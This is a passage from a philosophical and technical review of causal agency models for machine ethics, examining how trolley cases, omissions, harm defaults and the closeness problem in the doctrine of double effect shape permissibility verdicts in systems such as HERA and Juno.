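| Ten marksmen, all with live bullets | 0 each | 0.1 each | α each |

Beckers's scores can exceed 1, and a marksman who fired a blank scores 0, however willing he was to kill. That suits Beckers's aim, which is to measure responsibility for an outcome that the agent actually caused. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe their measure of blameworthiness as purely forward-looking, based on what the agent believed before acting, so a score of 0 for a marksman who cannot change anything is less absurd than it sounds. They defend a similar result for someone who votes for a candidate whom the army is certain to install anyway. Their formula has an advantage for a machine deciding what to do, because it tracks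 the difference that the machine's action will make, but Beckers's treatment of the firing squad is more convincing for judging people after the event. He does not try to define blame or praise, which he thinks would also require an account of harm and benefit, and possibly of intention.

Recent work continues to produce graded measures and extend them to groups. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) presents its score as a measure of responsibility for probabilistic causal models. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (2025) and *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) both concern systems with several agents.

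*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) studies agents who make decisions one after another. In its example, a car driver braked at a yellow light and the lorry behind hit his car. The lorry was so heavy that braking could not have prevented the collision. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would give the lorry driver a blameworthiness of 0 for the crash if the car driver was certain to brake. The car driver, who could presumably have avoided the crash by driving on, would get a high blameworthiness score for obeying the traffic light, unless the modeller counted breaking the law as a cost.

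## How the models handle omissions

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula scores acting and refraining the same way, so it rates a bystander who leaves the switch alone as fully blameworthy for five deaths. But many people judge harmful acts more harshly than equally harmful omissions, and philosophers disagree about whether an omission can cause anything at all. In HERA, whether an omission counts as a cause depends on how the modeller represents refraining.

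### Refraining as an action of its own

The 2017 switch model has an action variable for "refrain" as well as one for "throw". Lindner and colleagues give two reasons in a footnote. First, when there are more than two options, "not throw" is too vague to mean refraining, because someone who pulls an emergency brake also doesn't throw the switch. Second, they want refraining never to cause harm directly, though it may let harm happen.

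The models leave "refrain" out of the equations. The equation for the deaths of the five is "five die := not throw". To test whether refraining is a but-for cause of these deaths, one sets "refrain" to false and keeps "throw" at its actual value, which is also false. The five still die, so refraining is not a but-for cause of their deaths.

The modeller could instead write "five die := refrain". Every option makes exactly one action true, so both equations give the same outcome whichever option the bystander chooses. But with this equation, setting "refrain" to false saves the five, so refraining is a but-for cause of their deaths.

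| Throw | Refrain | Do the five die? ("not throw") | Do the five die? ("refrain") |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | no | no |
| false | true | yes | yes |
| false | false | yes | no |

The equations differ only in the last row, where the bystander neither throws the switch nor refrains from throwing it. That isn't one of the options, and it is hard to say what it would mean. The modeller therefore can't use the trolley story to decide which equation is right.

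The new equation also has an unwelcome effect on throwing the switch. If the bystander throws it and we set "throw" to false, "refrain" is still false, so the five survive anyway. Throwing the switch therefore no longer causes the rescue. It causes only the workman's death, which has a utility of −1, so the principle of double effect forbids it.

No other equation for the five solves the problem, because throwing causes their survival only if they die in the last row, and refraining causes their deaths only if they live in it. A modeller who wants both results needs a single variable for the choice, with "throw" and "refrain" as its two values, so that removing one option always selects the other. The modeller can then say that refraining *rather than throwing* caused the deaths.

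### Three answers from double effect

The utilitarian check forbids refraining in the switch case, and the Pareto check permits it. For double effect, Lindner and colleagues contradict themselves and do not explain the discrepancy. Their table of verdicts has "not applicable" for this principle. They explain that refraining has no direct consequences in their models, so it makes no sense to apply the principle to it. Yet in the same section they write that double effect permits refraining in the switch case, because the bystander's intentions are virtuous and the deaths are not part of a plan. They also write that refraining from the lie to Mr Smith is permissible because it brings about nothing.

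Read literally, the formula instead forbids refraining, which fails two of its conditions. The third condition requires the agent to intend something good, but agents can intend only consequences that their action influences, and refraining influences none. The fifth requires the direct consequences to add up to more than 0, but refraining has no direct consequences, so the total is 0. Since double effect also forbids lying to Mr Smith, the robot would have no permissible option.

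It therefore makes sense not to apply the formula to refraining, but "not applicable" is different from "permitted". If refraining had no verdict, a robot that performs only permitted actions could neither lie to Mr Smith nor refrain from lying. Calling refraining permitted lets the robot refrain from lying, but if the reason is that refraining brings about nothing, the robot is also permitted to stand by during any disaster.

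Another of their examples shows how much this can excuse. An overloaded boat will sink and drown all four people aboard unless the crew throw the heaviest one into the sea. The Pareto check forbids refraining, since throwing him overboard saves the other three and leaves nobody worse off. Double effect either doesn't apply to letting all four drown or permits it.

### Walking past someone who is drowning

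Lindner and Bentzen face the same problem with Kant's example of someone who has everything he needs and doesn't help others. In their version, Alice is drowning and Bob can rescue her or refrain. The model has one equation:

- Alice drowns := accident and not rescue

Drowning is bad for Alice and not drowning is good for her. The goal of "rescue" is that she doesn't drown, and "refrain" has no goals.

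The Kantian check permits Bob to walk past on either reading of "treating someone as a means". "Refrain" does not appear in the equation, so Bob's refraining causes nothing that affects Alice. He doesn't treat her as a means, so he need not treat her as an end. Lindner and Bentzen accept that Bob is not, strictly speaking, using Alice when he walks past.

Kant also thought that people should further one another's ends as far as they can. The meritorious principle is meant to reflect this by choosing among permitted actions according to how many people their goals benefit. The goal of rescuing Alice benefits one person, while refraining has no goal that benefits anyone, so Bob must rescue her.

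Under this principle, Bob's inaction is wrong whether or not he caused Alice to drown, which is an advantage. But the principle favours helping more people regardless of how much each one gains. If Bob could spend the same few minutes buying ice cream for two children, he would have to do that instead of saving Alice. Lindner and Bentzen mention a possible second condition, to prevent as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances. That would favour saving Alice, but they don't say which condition should take priority when the two conflict.

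The added principle also makes the two readings differ more in the switch case. On Reading 1, throwing the switch passes the Kantian check, and its goals benefit five people, so the meritorious principle requires it. On Reading 2, throwing the switch fails the Kantian check, so the bystander must refrain.

*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* instead represents an omission as the negation of an action and allows both actions and omissions to be causes. The paper acknowledges that philosophers still debate whether omissions can be causes, but argues that failing to help a drowning child clearly matters morally, and that accepting such examples requires treating omissions as causes. Accepting them doesn't require this, because under the meritorious principle Bob's failure to help is wrong even though it causes nothing.

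### A principle that forbids letting harm happen

The Asimovian principle is named after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer whose first law of robotics forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction. Lindner and colleagues define a plan as permissible under this principle if and only if no alternative plan would have avoided any of the bad facts in its final state.

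The Asimovian principle compares a plan with everything else the agent could have done, while do-no-harm compares it only with versions of itself with actions removed. Any plan that passes the Asimovian principle therefore also passes do-no-harm, but checking the Asimovian principle is as hard as checking the utilitarian one. The Asimovian principle depends only on which harms the agent could have avoided, so it doesn't matter whether refraining counts as a cause.

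In the switch case, both options fail because each leaves someone dead who would have lived if the bystander had chosen the other. Pulling the lever leaves the one workman dead, and doing nothing leaves the five dead. The footbridge case has the same result, with the heavy man in place of the workman.

The principle applies to each harm separately, without weighing one against another, so changing the number of people harmed makes no difference. If the choice were between a thousand deaths and a bruised arm, both options would still be impermissible. If there were an emergency brake that harmed nobody, braking would be the only permissible option. The principle suits a robot that can catch a falling child without hurting anyone. When every option causes harm, including doing nothing, the robot needs another principle to choose between them.

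### Ranking situations by how normal they are

HERA's switch model never treats refraining as a cause, while the Asimovian principle condemns every failure to prevent an avoidable harm. Many omissions seem to fall somewhere in between. Suppose a homeowner goes on holiday, the weather is hot, her neighbour doesn't water her flowers, and they die. It seems to matter whether the neighbour had promised to water them. But the equation is the same either way:

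- flowers die := hot and not watered

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) adds a ranking of situations by how normal they are. "Normal" can mean usual, or in keeping with a moral rule, a law, a policy or the way a thing is supposed to work. The ranking may leave some situations incomparable. An event counts as a cause only if the alternative situation that shows its effect is at least as normal as what actually happened. The more normal that alternative is, the stronger the case for calling the event *the* cause.

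For the heat, the alternative is a cool day without watering. For the neighbour's omission, it is a hot day with watering. Halpern and Hitchcock use the ranking to reconstruct four philosophical positions:

- Beebee and Moore deny that omissions are causes. This fits a ranking in which not acting is always more normal than acting. The hot day with watering is then less normal than what happened, so only the heat is a cause.
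- Lewis and Schaffer count omissions as full causes. This fits a ranking in which the two alternatives are about equally normal. It also makes every other neighbour who failed to water the flowers a cause of their death.
- Dowe and Hall give omissions a secondary status. Watering is then as normal as not watering, but the cool day is more normal than either, so the heat is the better cause.
- McGrath thinks it depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. If she had promised to, the hot day with watering is at least as normal as what happened, and her omission is a cause.

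Anyone who holds that omissions are never causes also needs a way to tell omissions from actions. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath, which one could describe as an action or as the omission of not breathing. HERA's modellers face the same difficulty when they decide which option to call "refrain". For example, a robot that keeps hold of a lever might be acting or refraining from letting go.

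With a ranking of situations by normality, the switch model can keep the equation "five die := not throw" and still distinguish between people who fail to throw the switch. If a passer-by is not supposed to touch the switch, the situation in which they throw it is less normal than what happened, so their inaction is not a cause of the deaths. The inaction of a signal operator whose job is to divert runaway trolleys is a cause.

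### Harm compared with a default

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, apply a similar idea to harm. Their model has a default utility, which is a level of well-being to compare the person's actual outcome with. An event, which may be a failure to act, harms a person if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The outcome is worse for the person than the default.
2. The event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

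In one example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the second condition holds. But Robin had no reason to expect them, so the default is not having them and the first condition fails. Batman failed to benefit Robin but did not harm him. If Robin had been Batman's caddy for years and had received a set every season, the default would plausibly be getting the clubs, and Batman would have harmed him by keeping them.

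The case of a waiter who gets no tip has the same causal structure as Robin's and can have the same utilities. Beckers and colleagues think that leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

The second condition prevents a high default from making every misfortune count as harm by the agent. Even if the default is perfect health, a surgeon who gives a patient the best available temporary relief has not harmed the patient, because no alternative would have been better.

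In the switch case, suppose that the default for the one workman is survival. The verdicts then depend on the default for the five:

| Default for the five | Refraining | Throwing the switch |
|---|---|---|
| They survive | harms the five | harms the one |
| They die, unless someone steps in | harms nobody | harms the one |

A rule against harming anyone would forbid both options under the first default, as the Asimovian principle does, and permit only refraining under the second, as the do-no-harm principle does. So the choice between these two principles can depend on what one thinks the five were entitled to expect.

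A rival definition of harm by Richens, Beard and Thompson uses a default action instead of a default utility. Beckers and colleagues point out that, under this definition, an agent who performs the default action never does harm. If the default action is doing nothing, no omission can be harmful, which is the starting point for HERA's "refrain" variable. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows clinical guidelines can still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction to the drug. A definition based on a default utility counts this as harm, because the patient ends up worse off than the default whatever the guidelines recommended.

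The verdict also depends on which alternatives are in the model. In another of their examples, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence and injures its driver, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. If the only other option in the model is to do nothing, the car harms Bob, but the manufacturer can reply that the alternative would have been worse. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have avoided both collisions. If the modeller adds "alert Bob" as an option, and Bob is right that he could have avoided both, the manufacturer loses that defence. An omission can therefore go unassessed because the modeller never listed the missing action.

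### Whether the default decides the case

One objection to these proposals is that they put the moral judgment into the default. If the neighbour's omission counts as a cause of the flowers' death only because she ought to have watered them, one cannot argue that she ought to have watered them because her omission caused their death.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a broader version of this worry, that norms would make causation subjective and value-laden. They reply that the equations are objective once someone has chosen suitable variables. The ranking is separate from the equations and doesn't affect what would happen under an intervention. But people use judgments about what actually caused an outcome largely to assign responsibility afterward, so it is reasonable for norms to affect those judgments. The choice of norms isn't arbitrary either, since a lawyer who claimed that a defendant's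 inaction caused some harm would have to argue for the norms behind the claim.

Beckers and colleagues consider disagreement about defaults a feature of their definition. Two people may agree on all the facts about a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain, but disagree about whether the doctor harms the patient only because they choose different defaults. Beckers and colleagues offer no general method for choosing a default.

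This reply is good for finding out where people disagree, but less satisfactory for a robot that has to work out what it may do, because the robot needs a default before it can start. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves note that a norm such as "don't cause problems" would be circular, since one can't tell whether somebody has broken it without first deciding what caused the problem.

The default therefore has to come from something one can establish independently, such as a promise, a job description or a law. In an experiment by Knobe and Fraser that Halpern and Hitchcock describe, a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and she has none left when she needs one. The department's policy allows only the assistants to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, people gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to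 the same claim about the assistant. One can tell from the policy who broke the rule without first deciding who caused the problem. *AUDITA* (2026), which presents a system for tracing bad outcomes among several autonomous agents, likewise counts omissions as causes, using what it calls "duty-indexed absence variables".

When the duty has an independent source, it identifies which omissions to examine, but the causal model's equations are still needed to determine whether those omissions made a difference. If a hailstorm destroyed the flowers on the first day of the holiday, the neighbour may have broken her promise, but she did not cause their death.

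What is usual can also differ from what is required. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a neighbour who agreed to water the flowers but is known to be unreliable, so nobody really expects her to do it. They suspect that people would blame her no less but would see her as less of a cause, because the homeowner was unwise to choose her. That may accurately describe how people judge, but it would be a poor rule for a permissibility check, since agents could excuse their omissions by failing often enough. A check on omissions should base its default on what the agent owes to others, even though the modeller must then supply another moral judgment.

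## How modelling choices change the verdict

Adding or removing a variable can reverse a verdict, even if the change leaves everyone exactly as well off under every option. Choosing variables seems more like reporting facts than setting a default or a utility does, because each variable only names something that may or may not happen, whereas setting a default or a utility is plainly a moral judgment.

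### The man who would have drowned anyway

Lindner and colleagues describe the overloaded boat with three equations:

- boat sinks := not throw
- heaviest man dies := throw or boat sinks
- other three die := boat sinks

As in the switch case, the utilities count deaths and survivals, with −1 or +1 for the heaviest man and −3 or +3 for the other three together. The crew throw him overboard to save the others.

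Throwing one of the four people in the boat overboard does not cause his death under the but-for test. If we change "throw" from true to false, the boat sinks and he drowns with everyone else. His death is therefore not a direct consequence of the action. The only direct consequence with a utility is the survival of the other three, worth +3, so the principle of double effect permits the action.

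Lindner and colleagues say that throwing the man overboard might seem to violate the condition on means but does not, because throwing him is not a but-for cause of his death. The verdict is right for their model, but the reason is wrong, since the condition concerns the effects of his death. The action meets the condition because the equation for whether the other three survive contains only the variable "boat sinks", so they would live even if an intervention saved him.

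It is odd to deny that people who throw a man into the sea cause him to drown. Halpern's 2015 definition avoids this result. The boat did not in fact sink, so one may hold it afloat while removing the throw:

| | Crew throw him | Boat sinks | He dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | yes | no | yes |
| Remove the throw | no | yes | yes |
| Remove the throw, hold the boat afloat | no | no | no |

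The sinking boat is a backup cause, like Billy with his rock, and by the last row the throw is an actual cause of the death. The next table shows the verdicts when actual causes replace but-for causes. Its Kantian verdicts apply when the modeller lists only death as bad for someone and only survival as good.

| Check on throwing him overboard | With but-for causes | With actual causes |
|---|---|---|
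| Utilitarian | permitted | permitted |
| Pareto | permitted | permitted |
| Deontological | permitted | permitted |
| Double effect | permitted, total +3 | permitted, total +2 |
| Do-no-harm | permitted | forbidden |
| Kantian, Reading 1 | permitted | permitted |
| Kantian, Reading 2 | permitted | forbidden |

The first three checks involve no causal test, so their verdicts cannot change. Double effect does involve one, but the man's death only lowers the total of the direct consequences and is still not a means to anything. If there were only one other passenger to save, however, the death would lower the total from +1 to 0, and double effect would forbid the throw.

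The do-no-harm verdict changes because the throw now causes something bad. The Kantian verdict changes on Reading 2 because the throw now affects the man, and none of the crew's goals is good for him. On Reading 1 he is not a means, since his death saves nobody. If the modeller also recorded that being thrown overboard is bad for him, the Kantian check would forbid the throw on both readings, under either definition of cause.

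But-for causes are enough for the boat case under the three principles that Lindner and colleagues define. Their library also includes a do-no-harm principle, and the right definition of cause for it depends on what the principle is meant to forbid. Someone who objects only to leaving people worse off can keep the but-for test, but someone who objects to killing will want a definition under which the crew killed the man.

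The wider definition works here only because the model has a separate variable for the boat. A modeller could leave it out:

- heaviest man dies := throw or not throw
- other three die := not throw

The outcomes are the same as before, but there is no longer a boat to keep afloat. The throw is therefore no longer an actual cause of his death, so the do-no-harm principle permits it again.

A modeller could also split his death into two bad consequences, "drowns at once := throw" and "drowns with the boat := boat sinks". The throw is then a but-for cause of his drowning at once, so do-no-harm forbids it under either definition. The Pareto check's verdict also changes, even though the check doesn't use causal links. In the original model it forbids refraining. In the split model the throw adds a bad consequence, so throwing him no longer dominates refraining, and the check allows the crew to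 let all four people drown.

### The house that would not evacuate

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, report a similar problem from the development of Juno. An agent that runs a smart home can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. A fire breaks out at night. The main equations are:

- lights on := turn on lights
- people can see := lights on or daylight
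- people leave := attempt evacuation and people can see
- people safe := people leave or no danger in house

Dennis and Fisher expected the agent to turn on the lights and evacuate the house, but the principle of double effect forbade this. Safety has a value of +10, and having the lights on has a value of −1 because it uses resources. People needed the lights to see their way out and reach safety, so "lights on" was a bad means to a good result. The other three options are no better, since none gets anybody out and their totals are 0 or less.

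Dennis and Fisher blame only the condition on means. By their own formulas, doing both also fails the two conditions on intentions. The intended consequences are "lights on", at −1, and "people leave", which has no stated utility. If a missing utility counts as 0, the agent intends something bad and nothing good. The +10 belongs to "people safe", which is not an intended consequence. For the same reason, the printed model forbids evacuating the house in daylight, when nobody needs the lights. Dennis and Fisher call the example a simplified version, so their working model may not have had this fault.

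The text and the formula also differ on the condition against intending anything bad. In the text, every intended consequence must have a utility of at least 0, as in HERA, but the formula requires a utility greater than 0, which would forbid an agent to intend anything neutral.

The authors of the earlier Juno paper could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of resources as a further consequence of the lights being on. In the model, this means adding "energy used := lights on", giving it the −1, and making "lights on" neutral. The table shows what this achieves, with "at least 0" as the rule for intended consequences:

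| Condition on doing both | As printed | Cost moved to "energy used" | "People safe" also intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The act is not bad | met | met | met |
| 2. Nothing bad intended | not met | met | met |
| 3. Something good intended | not met | not met | met |
| 4. No bad means | not met | met | met |
| 5. Positive total | met, +9 | met, +9 | met, +9 |

Moving the cost fixes the second and fourth conditions, but fixing the third also requires a change to the list of intentions. As part of their argument for formal verification, Dennis and Fisher use this case to show why it isn't enough for the people affected to approve a model. Every line of this model looks like common sense, and many people would miss what the lines imply together.

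There is another reason for the repair besides its giving the right answer. A lit lamp is bad only because of what it uses up, and Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, states double effect only for "basic evils", which are bad in themselves and not through their connection with something else. By that standard, the −1 should not have been assigned to the lights. But a bulb shines because it draws current, so if the −1 stands for the current used, it comes before the light and is a means after all. The repair works only if the −1 stands for something later, such as a higher bill.

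Another repair would restrict the condition on means to serious harms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents double effect as a principle about grave acts such as causing death, and mentions a dentist who probes for the place that hurts. Nobody thinks the dentist is wrong to cause a little pain as a means. In a causal agency model, the modeller would set a threshold and ignore any bad means whose value is above it. But −1 stands for some electricity in Juno's model and for a man's life in the trolley models, so all the models would need to share a scale.

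### The same repair on the footbridge

Dennis and Fisher do not apply their repair to the trolley problem. The model below is a new construction that does so, treating the heavy man's death as they treat the cost of the lights. In the original footbridge model, his death itself saves the five. Here, his body stops the trolley, and his death is a further consequence:

- body stops trolley := push
- man dies := body stops trolley
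- five die := not body stops trolley

"Body stops trolley" has a utility of 0, and the other numbers are the same as before. The two models agree on what happens if the agent pushes or refrains, but they differ under an intervention:

| Situation | Do the five die? (original) | Do the five die? (repaired) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pushes | no | no |
| The agent refrains | yes | yes |
| The agent pushes, but an intervention saves the man | yes | no |

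In the repaired model, the man's death has no effect on the five, so it is a side effect and the push passes the condition on means. The push also passes the other four conditions, because it is neutral in itself, the agent intends only the rescue, and the total is +4. The utilitarian, Pareto and deontological checks already permitted the push, so all the checks now agree. A robot that consulted a human only when its principles disagreed would therefore push the man without asking.

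A wider definition of causation doesn't help, because no path leads from the man's death to the rescue, whatever one holds fixed. Deriving the agent's intentions from preferences doesn't help either, because the agent needs the collision but not the death, as in the loop model that separates the two.

The repaired model is also more accurate, since a man who survived the collision would still have stopped the trolley. Someone who wants to forbid the push can give "body stops trolley" a negative number, arguing that being hit by a trolley is bad in itself. But a modeller could split that variable again, into the neutral fact that something heavy is in the way and the injury that follows. The certainty of the harm doesn't separate the two cases either, because in both repaired models the bad consequence always follows from the means.

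### The problem of closeness

Philosophers discussed this difficulty long before HERA, as the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett argued in 1981 that even a terror bomber need not intend to kill civilians. The bomber needs them only to seem dead until the enemy surrenders, so the plan would still have worked if they turned out to be alive after the war.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote Philippa Foot's story of a fat man who gets stuck in the mouth of a cave and traps the rest of his potholing party behind him as flood water rises. They have a stick of dynamite. Foot thinks it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant to blow him to pieces but only foresaw his death. She admits that it is hard to say how close a harm must be to what people aim at to count as part of their aim.

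McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explains that if agents intend as a means only what they believe to be strictly necessary for their end, double effect would condemn very little, since hardly anyone strictly needs another person to die. Roughley, in *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, traces a related worry to Pascal, who complained that the Jesuits could make almost any act permissible by redirecting the agent's intention. In a causal agency model, a modeller can do the same without changing the intentions, by splitting a variable until the harm is no longer on the path to the good result.

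**Tracing the causal sequence.** One reply to Bennett is that the bomber makes the civilians seem dead by killing them. *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect* points out that the bomber could have tried holograms or mind-altering drugs, but chose killing. If the modeller writes "seem dead := dead" and "surrender := seem dead", the condition on means forbids the raid. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends a general definition that fits this reply. An agent intends an effect if and only if it is the agent's end or the agent believes it is in the causal sequence leading to that end. This is easy to add to a model, since a program can list every variable on a path from the action to the goal. But it makes no difference to the repaired footbridge model, because the man's death isn't on the path.

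**Measuring the distance.** Foot's question suggests treating any harm that is close enough to a means as part of it. A crude measure of closeness is the number of arrows between them, but a modeller can add arrows at will, and in the smart home the energy cost is only one arrow from the lights. Roughley shows why better measures are hard to find. A causal link between what the agent aims at and the harm is too weak a test, since it would condemn a doctor who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, which double effect traditionally permits. Requiring a conceptual link is too strong, because even crushing a foetus's skull does not logically entail killing it. Stuchlik (2021) agrees in *The Closeness Problem* that a criterion is extremely difficult to state.

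McMahan adds that appealing to closeness can condemn too many acts. Suppose the only defence against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas say the defender may intend only to disable the attacker, while foreseeing his death. But if killing is close enough to "making someone seem dead" to count as intended, it is presumably also close enough to "disabling someone".

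**Identifying events.** Pruss asks whether the means and the harm are the same event. In his example, a magnate will save a million lives if you kill the first mammal you see in his zoo, and the first one you see is the zookeeper. Killing the mammal and killing the human are the same event, even if you say you intended only the first. On Pruss's version of double effect, an act is wrong in itself if the agent accomplishes a basic evil in carrying out the plan, however the agent thought of it.

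A modeller could apply this by marking some variables as names for the same event, or by merging them. Interventions help decide which ones. An intervention in which the mammal dies but the zookeeper survives makes no sense, so the two deaths should be one variable. An intervention in which the heavy man stops the trolley and survives is unlikely but makes sense, so his death should be a separate variable from his stopping the trolley. Pruss also holds that an effect is always distinct from its cause, which is how he defends the pilot who bombs a military target near civilians. By the same rule, the man's death is distinct from the collision that causes it. The identity check therefore rules out the zoo killing, but it rules out the push only if the collision is itself a basic evil.

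**Looking at what the agent does to people.** Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, abandons closeness. His version counts against any choice in which the agent deliberately affects someone for a purpose and this harms them, even if the agent doesn't intend the harm. He thinks such choices are objectionable because the agent presumes that the victim is available for the agent's purposes. The push now counts as objectionable, because the agent uses the man's body to stop the trolley and this kills him. Throwing the switch doesn't, because the bystander doesn't use the workman for any purpose.

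Fischer and colleagues object that Quinn's test depends too much on how things turn out. Suppose we send Mary to carry a box away from some valuable books, without telling her that it contains a bomb, and the bomb kills her. Now suppose we instead send her to put the books in a steel case, knowing that the bomb will probably kill her. She forgets her instructions, carries off the bomb and dies. In the second case, what we intended for her never happened, so it could not contribute to her death. Quinn's definition therefore puts this case in the less serious category, although her mistake should hardly make our conduct easier to justify.

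Quinn's test can also be too broad. McMahan points out that it would count against summoning someone for jury duty, which deliberately involves people and restricts their liberty. Quinn replies that the test applies only to acts that would violate a right anyway. McMahan thinks this restriction excuses too much. He imagines a passer-by who could save an accident victim by giving first aid at a small risk to herself. When she sees that the victim carries a donor card, she calls an ambulance instead, so that he will live just long enough for his organs to save two of her friends. If the victim had no right to her help, the restricted test gives no special objection to her plan.

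**McMahan's revision.** McMahan keeps Quinn's attention to people but bases the test on what the agent intends and believes. There is a special objection to an act if the agent intends an effect on a person that meets one of three descriptions:

- It is bad for that person in itself.
- The agent believes that it is bad for the person under another description.
- The agent believes that, in the circumstances, it is enough to cause the person significant harm, or a high probability of it.

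McMahan also allows "nullifiers", such as consent, a duty to undergo the harm, or the guilt of the person harmed, which can cancel the objection. Using the flame-thrower is permissible because the attacker is guilty, and summoning someone for jury duty is permissible because they have a duty to serve.

His third description fits structural equations well. The modeller starts from the option of refraining, sets the intended effect to true, and checks whether this causes significant harm to that person. In the repaired footbridge model, making the man's body stop the trolley kills him, so there is a special objection to the push. In the repaired smart home model, turning on the lights causes no significant harm to anyone, so there is no such objection. The test gives the right answer in both cases, however many steps the modeller puts between the means and the harm. It would also count against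 turning the trolley in the loop case, where Thomson would disagree.

The model would need several new inputs. Lindner and Bentzen's list of who gains or loses from what has only plus and minus signs, so it can record that the collision affects the heavy man only by marking the collision as good or bad for him. A neutral sign would solve this. The modeller would also have to record each nullifier and decide what counts as an effect on a person. If the modeller counted "trolley turns towards the workman" as an effect on the workman, the same objection would apply to throwing the switch.

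Quinn and McMahan both say that harms of this kind need a stronger justification, but neither proposes an absolute ban. A modeller could express this by multiplying these harms by some factor before adding up the total. If every life counts equally, a factor of 5 or more forbids pushing one person to save five, but saving enough people would still justify the push.

| Answer | What to add to the model | Repaired push | Repaired smart home |
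|---|---|---|---|
| Causal sequence | nothing, or a list of variables on the path | permitted | permitted |
| Distance | a measure that nobody has found | depends on the measure | depends on the measure |
| Same event | which variables name one event | permitted, unless the collision is a basic evil | permitted |
| Quinn | who is involved in what | special objection | permitted |
| McMahan | effects on people, beliefs and nullifiers | special objection | permitted |

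McMahan's answer handles these examples best, but *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys several versions of the problem and argues that the strongest, a dilemma, remains unsolved. A modeller can still run each check on both a coarse model and a finer one. If the verdict changes, someone has to decide whether the means and the harm are really separate.

### Whether intention matters to permissibility

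Closeness would matter less if, contrary to double effect, an agent's intentions did not affect what the agent may do. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon distinguishes using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it afterwards to judge how well someone decided. He thinks double effect seems plausible partly because people confuse these two uses, though he leaves open whether intention affects permissibility in other cases. In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) calls the appeal of double effect illusory. On his account, a bad intention shows what was wrong with the agent's reasoning but does not by itself make a permissible act impermissible.

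In HERA, a bystander who hates the workman and intends his death may not throw the switch, so five people die because of the bystander's state of mind. *Double-effect Reasoning Defended* describes Scanlon's similar complaint that a defender of double effect tells a badly motivated agent not to do what the agent ought to do. Scanlon would permit the act and blame the agent. Steinhoff, whose argument Moschella summarises, adds that the usual pairs of cases differ in more than intention. When he holds everything else constant, he sees no difference in permissibility.

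Karol Wołk observes that Scanlon presents his target as an absolutist version of double effect, in which permissibility depends solely on intention. In HERA's formula, only two of the five conditions use the list of intentions, but those two are enough to forbid the hateful bystander's rescue, so the objection still applies.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, replies that such objections misunderstand the role of intention in double effect. He distinguishes types of act from particular acts, so that permissibility need not depend on the character of the person acting. A modeller could similarly permit an option if it passes double effect with at least one list of intentions that an agent could have. The hateful bystander may then throw the switch, because someone could throw it solely to save the five. The push in the original footbridge model remains forbidden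 with any list, because the condition on means doesn't refer to intentions. The agent's actual intentions would matter only for judging the agent afterwards.

This version relies heavily on the condition on means, and Roughley thinks a purely causal reading of that condition is absurd. He imagines a pilot who bombs a munitions depot to shorten the war, foreseeing that children in a nearby school will die. The enemy surrenders, but only because of the children's deaths. Read causally, the condition forbids the raid because it ended the war, but would not have forbidden the same raid if it had achieved nothing. This is a strong objection to judging the pilot afterwards by equations he did not know. It has less force when a robot checks its own options, because the robot uses the causal links in its own model. If that model predicts that the deaths would bring about the surrender, it already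 includes the fact that a raid meant to end the war would work through them.

Some intuitions seem to depend on the agent's actual intentions. McMahan (2009) notes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that many moral beliefs found across periods and cultures appear to presuppose that intention can affect permissibility. His 1994 paper isolates the issue with two cases. A man asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and roll up the car windows, ignoring a one-in-a-million risk of lightning. Another man makes the same request, hoping that lightning will strike his uncle so that he can inherit a fortune. Lightning kills both uncles.

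The models of the two requests have the same equations, outcomes and probabilities, and differ only in the list of intentions. McMahan thinks this difference transforms the morality of the act. The version of the check that requires only that some acceptable list exist permits both requests, since someone could innocently want the windows closed. Scanlon's distinction would allow the same verdict, while blaming only the second man. Anyone who thinks the second man is not permitted even to ask needs a check that uses his actual intentions.

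## Comparison with people's moral judgements

Philosophers who argue from cases like McMahan's two uncles rely on readers to share their judgments, but seldom check whether they do. Psychologists check by describing such cases to many people and changing one feature at a time. Their experiments can show whether a distinction in the causal model, such as the one between a means and a side effect, affects people's judgments, but not whether a principle is right. If most people approve of an act that double effect forbids, defenders of the principle can reply that most people are wrong, though they would then need to explain why the mistake is so common. The results are more directly relevant to describing how people judge and to designing robots whose choices people will accept.

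### Which dilemmas feel harder

Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017), in *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, used causal agency models to predict how hard people would find a choice. The utilitarian and Pareto checks disagree about refraining in the switch case but agree about the overloaded boat. Kuhnert and colleagues reasoned that the switch case should feel harder because a person has to resolve this disagreement.

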